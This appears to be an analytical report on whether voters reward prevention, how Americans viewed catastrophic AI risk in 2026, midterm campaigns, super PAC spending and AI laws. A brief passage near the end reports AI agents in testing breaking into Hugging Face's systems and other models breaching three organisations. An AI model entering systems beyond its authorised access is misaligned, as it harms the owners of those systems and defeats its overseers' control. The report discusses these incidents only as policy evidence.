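### When politicians invest in the future

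Evidence from other countries on the timing of elections is mixed. Ogami cites research in which democracies passed fewer climate laws in election years, but also a study in which members of the US House of Representatives were more likely to support environmental policies shortly before an election. Members who received large donations from the oil and gas industry usually voted against such policies, but moved towards the public's position when they needed its votes. An approaching election can therefore help a long-term policy that voters already favour and an industry opposes, which could well be true of AI safety rules.

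How safe politicians feel in office matters more consistently. In several studies, those who were less likely to lose office were more willing to reform pensions, tax petrol or strengthen climate policy. But less competition would not necessarily be good for prevention in general, since politicians who are safe from defeat can also ignore voters who want protection.

Sharing power also tends to help, because a party that expects to keep some influence after it loses has less reason to fear that its successors will undo its work. Bringing employers and trade unions into negotiations has a similar effect, because the government can weaken opposition to a policy by compensating those who would lose from it. Budget cuts do harm, though unevenly, since governments tend to cut infrastructure and research, whose benefits arrive slowly, more than education and childcare.

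News coverage can also change politicians' minds. In an American experiment, local politicians who learned about news reports of infrastructure failures became more willing to raise fees for repairs, but only if they had faced an opponent in their last election. They may have expected the coverage to help them justify the cost to voters.

Most of these findings are correlations from wealthy democracies, and many concern climate policy, partly because Ogami searched for it specifically. They are better evidence of which conditions tend to accompany long-term policies than of what would happen if a country changed its institutions.

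### Whether disasters prompt prevention

If voters overlook invisible dangers, a disaster should make prevention easier. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, had this effect for a time. Experts had long warned about weak levees in California's Central Valley, but the state acted on a large scale only after Katrina. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Support was 67% in Los Angeles County, which would receive little of the money.

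The concern faded quickly, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called hurricane protection the top concern. The second question allowed only one answer, which explains part of the fall but probably not most of it. Less famous disasters may not prompt prevention at all. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties with more damage received significantly more relief spending but not significantly more preparedness spending.

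In *Defocusing disasters?*, a working paper from the Grantham Research Institute in London, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) argue that the worst disasters can delay preventive action. A disaster makes people more worried about the future, which favours prevention. But it also destroys wealth and forces the government to spend on rebuilding, which leaves less money and attention for anything else. In their model, the second effect can outweigh the first if the damage is severe enough.

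They illustrate this with storms that hit Western Europe in early 1990. Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had far more climate-related disasters that year than usual. Over the next decade, these countries had on average 0.3 fewer laws to cut greenhouse gas emissions than their neighbours, although public concern about global warming had risen most where the damage was greatest.

Galanis and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as proof. It is fragile because it depends on four countries and a simple count of laws. The count shows none of them passing an emissions law until 1997, but Denmark began taxing carbon dioxide in 1992, so the count evidently misses important measures. Cutting emissions also does little to protect a country from the next storm. A government that responded appropriately to a disaster by strengthening its sea walls would look inactive in these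 data.

However, the paper also cites other research that found little or no increase in climate laws after disasters, which weakens the prediction that action on AI will follow incidents. An attack that used AI to shut down hospitals would frighten voters, but it would also keep officials busy restoring services and looking for the culprits. A law would be most likely to follow if someone had already drafted it and public attention lasted until it passed.

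### Why votes and surveys disagree

Healy and Malhotra found that voters give no credit for preparedness, while Christensen and Rapeli found that people hardly mind waiting several years for a benefit. These findings may differ because people exaggerate their patience in surveys, where they don't have to give anything up. Some findings suggest that they do. Americans discounted the future more when researchers drew their attention to the costs they would bear themselves, and Canadian politicians became less far-sighted when they read about angry residents. Europeans say they support more spending on education, but support drops sharply if the money has to come from pensions or unemployment benefits.

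Exaggeration is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Respondents in the Finnish experiment were not told that it was about patience, and they openly disliked higher taxes, which people trying to look public-spirited would have hidden. California's vote on flood control was a real one that committed the state to billions of dollars of debt. But borrowing spreads the cost over many years, so the vote is better evidence of support for prevention than of willingness to pay for it immediately.

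A better explanation is that survey respondents judge a single policy after being told its costs and benefits, while voters in a presidential election judge a whole government on everything from taxes to wars. A voter may never have heard of the levee the government strengthened, so she can sincerely support flood control and still give no credit to the president who paid for it. This explanation also fits the strong support for prevention in surveys on disaster policy.

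People may also judge the past differently from the future. Ogami describes an American experiment in which people discounted future benefits only modestly, and valued them more than benefits equally far in the past. They also preferred to face unavoidable losses, such as job losses, immediately rather than later. Voters who are patient about a government's plans can therefore still be quick to forget its past results, and elections depend heavily on how voters judge those results.

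Surveys are therefore a reasonable guide to whether the public would accept a preventive policy, though they probably overstate support when the policy would cost people money. They are a poor guide to whether a politician would gain votes by adopting it, and the election results are better evidence on that question.

### Institutions that speak for the future

Some countries have created official bodies to counter short-termism. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 MPs respond once a parliamentary term to a government report on long-term questions and commission their own studies, often on new technology. The committee rarely handles bills and cannot block them. In Wales, a 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise them and review their work. Public bodies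 must respond to the commissioner's recommendations but can reject them.

It is hard to tell how much difference such bodies make. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed, but it also cited the cost. Finnish respondents in the conjoint experiment were patient, but a country with patient voters is also more likely to set up a committee for the future. These bodies can also disappear. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term.

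Neither the Finnish committee nor the Welsh commissioner changes what a politician gains or loses at an election. The research on doubt suggests they could still help by making long-term promises more believable, for instance by publicly checking whether a government has kept them. Legally protecting a policy's funding might do more, since Jacobs and Matthews found that such rules directly increase support.

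### Events without precedent

Storms, pensions and failing bridges are familiar problems. In the three years before each election, 95% of the counties Healy and Malhotra studied had at least one damaging natural event, yet voters did not reward preparedness. They would have even less reason to reward preparation for a danger that has never materialised. Politicians also could not point to a proven return on that preparation, because calculations like the one behind the $15 figure depend on records of past damage.

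Doubt is also likely to matter more for AI than for pensions. Respondents in the pension experiment could doubt that a reform would work or that politicians would keep their word, but Social Security's financial problems were well documented. With a catastrophic AI system, voters may also doubt that the danger exists. Delay could matter less, because some researchers expect such systems within a few years, and the Finnish respondents did not mind waiting that long.

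Politicians do sometimes spend heavily to guard against a new kind of threat. The US government invested large sums in airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but by then thousands of people had died, and passengers could see the new measures every time they flew. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the same incentives may have led the government to spend too much on airport security. Voters who reward visible protection can lead politicians to take the wrong precautions, as well as too few.

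The effect sizes in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how voters would respond to catastrophic AI risk. The Canadian finding about politicians' beliefs may be more applicable. A legislator deciding whether to guard against an unprecedented disaster can't look back at how voters reacted to similar decisions, as a councillor deciding about a bridge can with earlier roadworks, and so has to rely even more on guessing what voters want.

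## How much voters worry about catastrophic AI risk, and whether it decides votes

In autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were concerned that AI might threaten humanity, but few ranked AI near the top of their reasons for voting. A politician gains from guarding against a danger only if some voters would change their vote because of it, and questions about worry don't measure that.

### How worried Americans are

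Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). The word "potentially" includes unlikely outcomes, and someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be concerned. The 38% is probably a better measure of how many people are seriously worried.

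Many of the 73% may fear people misusing AI more than AI acting on its own. When asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot's help and an AI system that escapes its developer's control could both threaten human survival, but stopping them would require different rules.

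Reuters/Ipsos asked voters more directly about loss of control in a poll the same autumn, and 62% said AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. Majorities also said that the Trump administration (57%) and Congress (54%) were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough.

The figure on loss of control had hardly changed since August 2025, despite a year of warnings about rogue AI agents. Perhaps most people inclined to worry already did, or few had followed the news. The August 2025 poll, of 4,446 adults, also found that other worries were at least as common. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that 77% worried about AI causing political chaos, 71% about it putting too many people out of work permanently, and 61% about the electricity it needs. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports that 67% expected AI to have consequences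 beyond our control, though that might include harms such as a flood of fake videos.

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this of protecting workers. About half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could call every goal important, so the order of the goals is more informative than the percentages. The order suggests that President Trump's main argument against slowing down, that China would gain an advantage, persuades fewer people than the case for human control.

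Most people also accept that safety may mean slower progress. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. When the pollsters offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Respondents had to choose between the options, so a tendency to agree with any statement can't explain that result. In both questions, though, the burden falls mainly on AI companies, so support might be weaker for rules that cost the public money.

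Evidence from outside the United States that separates catastrophic risks from everyday ones is scarcer. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Respondents worried more about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about human extinction. Reading headlines about extinction made them more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. But voters have only one vote per race, so at an election they have to weigh the two kinds of risk against each other and against every other issue.

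### Why worry may not change a vote

A simple model of voting shows what else is needed. Suppose a voter is choosing between candidates A and B. For each issue, she multiplies the weight she gives it (*w*, its salience) by how much better A seems than B on that issue (*d*, which is negative if B seems better). She then adds up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …

The voter chooses A if *S* is positive and B if it is negative. For example, Ruth, the imagined voter who distrusts both officials and AI companies, might give the cost of living a weight of 5 and AI safety a weight of 2. She rates A two points better on the cost of living and B three points better on AI safety. *S* is then (5 × 2) − (2 × 3) = 4, so she votes for A despite preferring B on AI. Her weight on AI safety would have to rise above 3.3 to change her vote. If she saw no difference between the candidates on AI, *d*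 would be zero and her worry about it would not affect her vote, however strong it was.

Most Americans saw little difference between the parties on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. In an earlier survey by Navigator Research, a polling project aligned with the Democrats, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted Republicans more.

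In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. That could have given Democrats an advantage, but many of those adults would have voted against his party anyway. Voters who disapprove of his handling of AI also can't assume that their local Democrat would do better, especially if that candidate has never mentioned it.

### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

Polls that list AI alongside other issues come closer to measuring how much it matters to voters. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on 8 October, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy (84%), the future of democracy (73%) and healthcare (68%), and slightly ahead of the environment and climate policy (41%).

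Respondents could call an issue very important without ranking it above any other. The percentages for all 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. AI, at 44%, was below the average of 51%. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54% called it very important, compared with 34% of supporters of Republican candidates, but it still ranked only ninth among the Democratic supporters.

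Asking people to name a few priorities is a stricter test. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts which issue should be a top priority for Congress. Threats to democracy came first with 37%, followed by inflation and the cost of living with 34%. The answers add up to more than 100%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one. In the project's separate national surveys, the share who chose AI as a priority rose from 7% to 21%.

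AI therefore tripled as a priority in one series, while the fear of losing control of it barely moved in another. The two series have different samples and dates, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that growing fear of catastrophe was not the main reason AI became a bigger political issue. Jobs and data centres (the warehouses of computers that run AI) are more likely reasons. People who already feared catastrophe may also have begun to give it more weight, which would not show up in answers to a question about worry.

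The strictest test of whether an issue decides votes is to ask voters to name only their most important one. In a survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling company TrueDot, dated 29 October and described in Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), only 3% named data centres, ranking them 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for the survey and needs data centres, so it had an interest in a low figure. But AI also ranked well below the cost of living in other polls, including an AP-NORC survey cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

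A very small group can still decide a close race. If 3% of voters cared most about data centres and favoured one candidate by two to one, they would add one percentage point to that candidate's margin. The real effect would be smaller, because some of these voters would have supported the same candidate anyway.

### What the exit polls measured

The most quoted figure comes from NBC's exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) gives the national sample as 79,668. Voters rated how much each of five issues mattered to their vote, from a crucial factor to no factor at all. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90%, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%.

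With a sample that large, sampling error matters much less than the wording. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) points out that AI and data centers came last of the five issues. But the pollsters chose the list, which left out healthcare and many other subjects, so last place is weak evidence of where AI ranks among all issues. The average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major, so 56% is less impressive than it sounds. The share who called AI and data centers crucial, 23%, is a better estimate of how many people gave the subject a lot of weight.

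TrueDot showed how much a question's format can affect such figures. It split its sample in half at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes. It then asked only those people how much. The margin of error for the difference between the halves is about four points, so chance can't explain the 24-point gap.

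Lundry's explanation is that many people will say an issue mattered at least a little if asked how much it mattered, but will say it didn't matter if first asked whether it did. NBC offered "no factor" as an answer alongside three that gave the issue at least some weight. The 56% might have been much lower if NBC had first asked whether AI and data centers mattered at all.

The table compares the main results from the weeks around the election.

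| Survey | What voters were judging | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | AI | 44% very important to their vote |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers | 56% crucial or major factor, including 23% crucial |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, direct question | Candidates' positions on data centres | 57% influenced "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, after a yes-or-no question | Candidates' positions on data centres | 33% influenced |
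| TrueDot, single choice | Most important of 15 issues | 3% data centres |

All these figures depend on people knowing why they voted as they did, which they often don't. A lifelong Democrat may sincerely call data centres crucial to their vote, even though they would have voted for the Democrat without the issue. People also tend to adopt the positions of the party they already support, and then give those positions as their reasons.

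Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, offers some evidence that opposition to data centres affected votes. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But voters who had moved towards the Democrats for other reasons, such as prices or the war in Iran, might then have adopted the party's view of data centres.

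Better evidence would come from a conjoint experiment on invented candidates whose party, tax plans, position on data centres and position on AI safety varied at random. It would still overstate how much a candidate's position on AI safety affects votes in a real election, because many voters never learn what that position is.

### What voters who named AI had in mind

NBC's 56% figure combines voters with very different concerns because the question covered AI and data centers together. News reports also describe the exit-poll results differently. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers", which leaves out anyone who was thinking only about AI models. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports NBC's result as being about data centers alone.

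If voters called the combined subject a crucial or major factor whenever either part of it mattered that much to them, the share who cared about AI for reasons other than data centres could be anything from zero to 56%. TrueDot's results barely narrow this range. If 57% of voters cared about data centres, as its direct question suggests, data centres alone could account for the whole exit-poll figure. If only 33% did, at least 23% of voters must have had something else about AI in mind, but they could all have been thinking about jobs rather than catastrophic risk.

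Surveys on why people dislike data centres suggest that fear of an AI catastrophe was a minor reason. In TrueDot's poll, the leading worry was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI (15%), strain on the power grid (15%) and water use (13%). In the survey described in Talking Points Memo, people answered in their own words, and 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs. Bills may have ranked lower there because people had no list to remind them. In each survey, about one person in seven cited AI, but some of them were probably worried about jobs or privacy, so fewer were thinking of a catastrophe. Neither survey would include voters who fear advanced AI but don't mind data centres.

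Opposition to data centres may also reflect a more general unease about AI. CBS News found that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre in their community. Those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fears of losing their jobs and of rising energy prices. His group campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI, but he did not mention catastrophe in that explanation.

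Some voters may not separate AI from the cost of living. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that people see the two as a single threat from a system already rigged for the elite. In its research, 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for AI replacing workers across entire industries. Voters who think this way might find it odd to be asked whether they were voting on AI or on prices.

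For an issue to decide votes, voters need to be able to tell where candidates stand on it. They can also do this for data centres, but mostly not for catastrophic risk. A candidate either supports or opposes a local data centre, and people know which answer they want. Pew Research Center found that 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres near them, while 8% liked such leaders. Among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them. But nearly all politicians can say they want AI to be safe, and a voter would need to know a good deal about licensing and testing to distinguish their plans for preventing a catastrophe.

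Pollsters could find out what voters mean by asking about each concern separately. They could randomly split a sample into thirds and ask one group how much data centres influenced their vote, another about jobs lost to AI, and the third about the danger of AI systems escaping human control. A yes-or-no question at the start would let people say the subject had not affected their vote.

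## What politicians did about AI risk in 2025 and 2026

The theory of electoral short-termism predicts that politicians will attend mostly to AI harms that voters can already see, act on catastrophic risk mainly after incidents, and prefer cheap or symbolic measures. Their conduct in 2025 and 2026 fits the first prediction well and the other two less closely. The campaign for the November 2026 US midterms is the best test of the first prediction, because candidates had a strong incentive to talk about whatever they thought would win votes.

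### What candidates talked about

Candidates who attacked AI mostly attacked data centres. In Ohio's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown ran an advertisement calling Republican incumbent Jon Husted "the face of data centers", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent, Senator Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that advertisements accused Graham of caring more about promoting the president's data centre than the cost of living. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control ran on platforms that took a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

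Some Republicans changed their position on data centres during the campaign. In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott said Texas would be the epicentre of AI development, but in 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said his pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction.

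Democrats had already tried similar messages in the off-year elections of November 2025. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) reported that they won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI. Candidates called for technology companies to pay more for their energy, and attacks on chatbots that gave children dangerous advice also worked well. But Democrats did well generally that month, so these wins are weak evidence that the messages helped.

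A few candidates raised concerns about AI beyond data centres and chatbots. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, wanted a new federal agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But when he called AI the most important issue of the election, he tied it to jobs and affordability, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). William Lawrence won a Michigan House seat after campaigning mainly against local data centres, and he also called for a pause in AI development. Georgia's senator Jon Ossoff spoke of the risk of human extinction, but by then he had already won his election.

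The campaign therefore fits the first prediction. Candidates talked mainly about AI harms that voters could see, and some who wanted to prevent a catastrophe linked that aim to electricity bills or jobs. But this is evidence of short-termism only if the candidates privately thought catastrophe was the greater danger.

### The money behind the campaign

Most of the AI industry's political spending on AI went through two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First, led by two former members of Congress, one from each party, wants stronger safeguards.

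| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei; other AI safety advocates |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Money spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (two races undecided at the time) | 10 of 17 |

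Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives the amounts raised. It counts only the affiliate Public First Action on that side and attributes half of its money to Anthropic. The other figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A separate tracker put spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two totals differ partly because Leading the Future also spent on other contests, including more than $2 million on Florida's race for governor.

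Anthropic's role is less direct than the table suggests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money not go towards elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

The networks' largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher. The result was not a defeat for AI regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

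Voters who saw the advertisements might not have known that AI was at stake. One of Leading the Future's first, in December 2025, supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that it praised him for promoting "American technology investment" in the race with China and never directly mentioned AI. Curi found that both networks' television and online advertisements largely avoided the subject. Leading the Future had good reason to avoid it because AI was unpopular. Public First's avoidance is more surprising because its donors want politicians to take AI risk seriously. The most likely explanation is that its strategists thought other subjects would win more votes.

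Both networks largely withdrew from competitive races after the primaries. According to Sledge, they spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of the direct spending he analysed up to late October went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The main exception was South Carolina, where two linked groups spent $4.8 million on Graham, who lost.

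These choices make the success rates in the table nearly meaningless. A group that supports candidates in safe seats will back many winners without changing any results. It may still gain access to those winners, but they won't necessarily agree with it. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

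Both networks also spent much less than some other donors. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, and the cryptocurrency industry's main group spent $166 million. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that many of the biggest spenders got little for their money.

### Whether AI decided any races

Democrats won the national House vote by 56% to 42%, the largest midterm margin for either party in 50 years, and took at least 47 seats from Republicans, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Democrats held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44.

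Many people in politics gave AI part of the credit. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Bores calling an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite" for a campaign. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (in favour of accelerating it). When it published its analysis, 15 House Republicans had lost, and 13 of them had ratings on the accelerating side.

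That last figure means little without the equivalent figure for all Republicans in competitive seats. If 87% of them favoured accelerating AI, then about 87% of the losers would too, even if no voter cared about the issue. The 15 losers also account for less than a third of the seats that Republicans eventually lost.

A better test is whether Republicans did worse than the national swing where data centres dominated the campaign. Across 411 House races that both parties contested, the average shift towards the Democrats since 2024 was 14.8 points, according to Political Wire's *The 30 House Districts That Shifted the Most in 2026* (2026). Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points in 2024, and Brown won it by about five, a shift of about 16 points. That is only slightly more than the average, although Ohio had some of the most prominent data-centre advertising and Brown had the advantage of being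 a former senator. Trump won South Carolina by 18 points, so the shift there was more than 18. The extra three points or more could reflect data centres, the candidates, or Andrews's other policies, such as phone-free schools.

The exit polls also suggest that the advertising in Ohio had little extra effect. The Cato Institute notes that 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, compared with 56% nationally. However, comparing Ohio with the national average would miss an effect that was the same everywhere. If Republicans lost two points in every district because of AI, the average swing would already include that loss, and Ohio would look normal.

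Other causes of the midterm result are easier to identify. A president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Strength In Numbers' *Trump wasn’t on the ballot, but Trumpism was* (2026), by a polling analyst, argues that the result had many causes but puts Trump's own unpopularity first. The largest shifts came in districts with large Hispanic populations, and Hispanic voters nationally moved about 30 points towards the Democrats.

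The claim that data centres decided races for Democrats is most plausible for individual upsets. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, where a Democrat won unexpectedly. But upsets were common in 2026. Democrats won every House race that three leading forecasters had called a toss-up in mid-September. With so many surprising wins, some would have occurred in places with an unpopular data centre by chance.

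AI may well have changed the outcome of a few close contests, but it is very unlikely to have decided who controls the House. Even if it added two points to the Democrats' national margin, they would have won by 12 points without it.

Politicians' beliefs about the result may matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, called it an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake in American politics. In the survey of Canadian politicians, those who thought voters were short-sighted were less willing to choose the long-term option. If members of Congress now believe that voters punish politicians who are friendly to the AI industry, they may support regulation even if few people based their vote on the issue.

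### What voters decided about data centres

*Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a count by the election website Ballotpedia in which voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres during 2026, 46 of them in favour of tighter limits. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Other counts range from 40 to 46 measures, depending on the dates they cover and what they include.

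Some of the measures banned data centres permanently, while others limited their size or required extra approvals. In Kansas, one measure imposed a ten-year ban, which only another public vote could lift, on any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

In one tracker's early results, reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, all 33 measures to limit data centres were set to pass and 11 of the 13 measures to permit them were set to fail, so voters were not just agreeing with whatever the ballot proposed. But the places that voted were not typical. Local opponents have to organise before a measure reaches the ballot, and 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio.

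The votes show that many people will accept restrictions on the AI industry when they object to something nearby, even if their town gives up the tax revenue and construction jobs a data centre might have brought. The votes don't show whether people would reward politicians for making AI models safer. The effect on the industry was modest. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027.

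### Laws on catastrophic risk and on nearer harms

Legislators paid more attention to catastrophic risk than candidates did. The table sorts the main measures by the harm they address and shows whether each lets officials stop the release of a dangerous model.

| Measure | Main concern | Stage by early December 2026 | Power to stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Law since September 2025 | None |
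| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Law since December 2025, in force from January 2027 | None |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Several, including catastrophic risk | Law since 2024, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes |
| EU duties for "high-risk" uses | Nearer harms, such as unfair hiring | Law since 2024, postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Not yet in force |
| Colorado's AI Act | Nearer harms, such as discrimination | Law since 2024, replaced in May 2026 by lighter rules | None |
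| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | Bill in Congress since July 2026 | Yes, in an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Catastrophic risk | Bill in Congress since September 2026 | Yes |
| White House accord | AI safety in general | Voluntary agreement since September 2026 | None |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Energy costs and permits | Senate vote of 73 to 25 in November to advance it | None |

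California's SB 813 falls between the two kinds. As introduced in 2025, it would have let private organisations certify AI systems as safe and given the developers of certified systems some protection from lawsuits over harm.

In the US, nearly all the binding rules on AI come from the states. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

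The California and New York laws count against a strict version of the first prediction, because both deal with disasters no voter has experienced. The European Union is an even clearer exception. In 2026 it postponed duties meant to protect people from unfair decisions about jobs and credit, while its powers over the most capable models took effect on time. These powers let the European Commission demand information from developers, fine them and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

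The theory can partly explain the European case. Voters don't elect the Commission directly, and most of the companies that build the most capable models are American, so foreigners bear much of the cost. By contrast, the postponed duties would have applied to thousands of European businesses. On this reading, the EU acted on catastrophic risk because it had little to lose politically by doing so, though sincere concern would have led to the same result.

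In 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but in autumn 2026 it still had no such bill. The government's AI Security Institute tests new models with the developers' agreement and cannot block a release.

### Whether action followed the summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. These incidents harmed far fewer people than the disasters in the theory, but they are a reasonable test of the second prediction because they resembled the loss of control that researchers had warned about.

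The laws in California and New York and the EU's rules all came before these incidents, so politicians do not always wait for something to go wrong before acting. In California and New York, years of warnings from researchers and public interest in AI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 may have partly substituted for an incident.

Work on the FRONTIER Act also began before July. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a framework on 4 June (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). They introduced the bill on 23 July, about a week after news of the Hugging Face attack. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The sponsors had done most of the work before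 the attack, so the attack can explain at most why the bill then gained attention.

Much of the activity after July addressed similar incidents. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. The bill defines superintelligence to include a system that can enter secured computers without permission. At the end of that month Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, which promised internal controls and outside auditors. In November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting, along with audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

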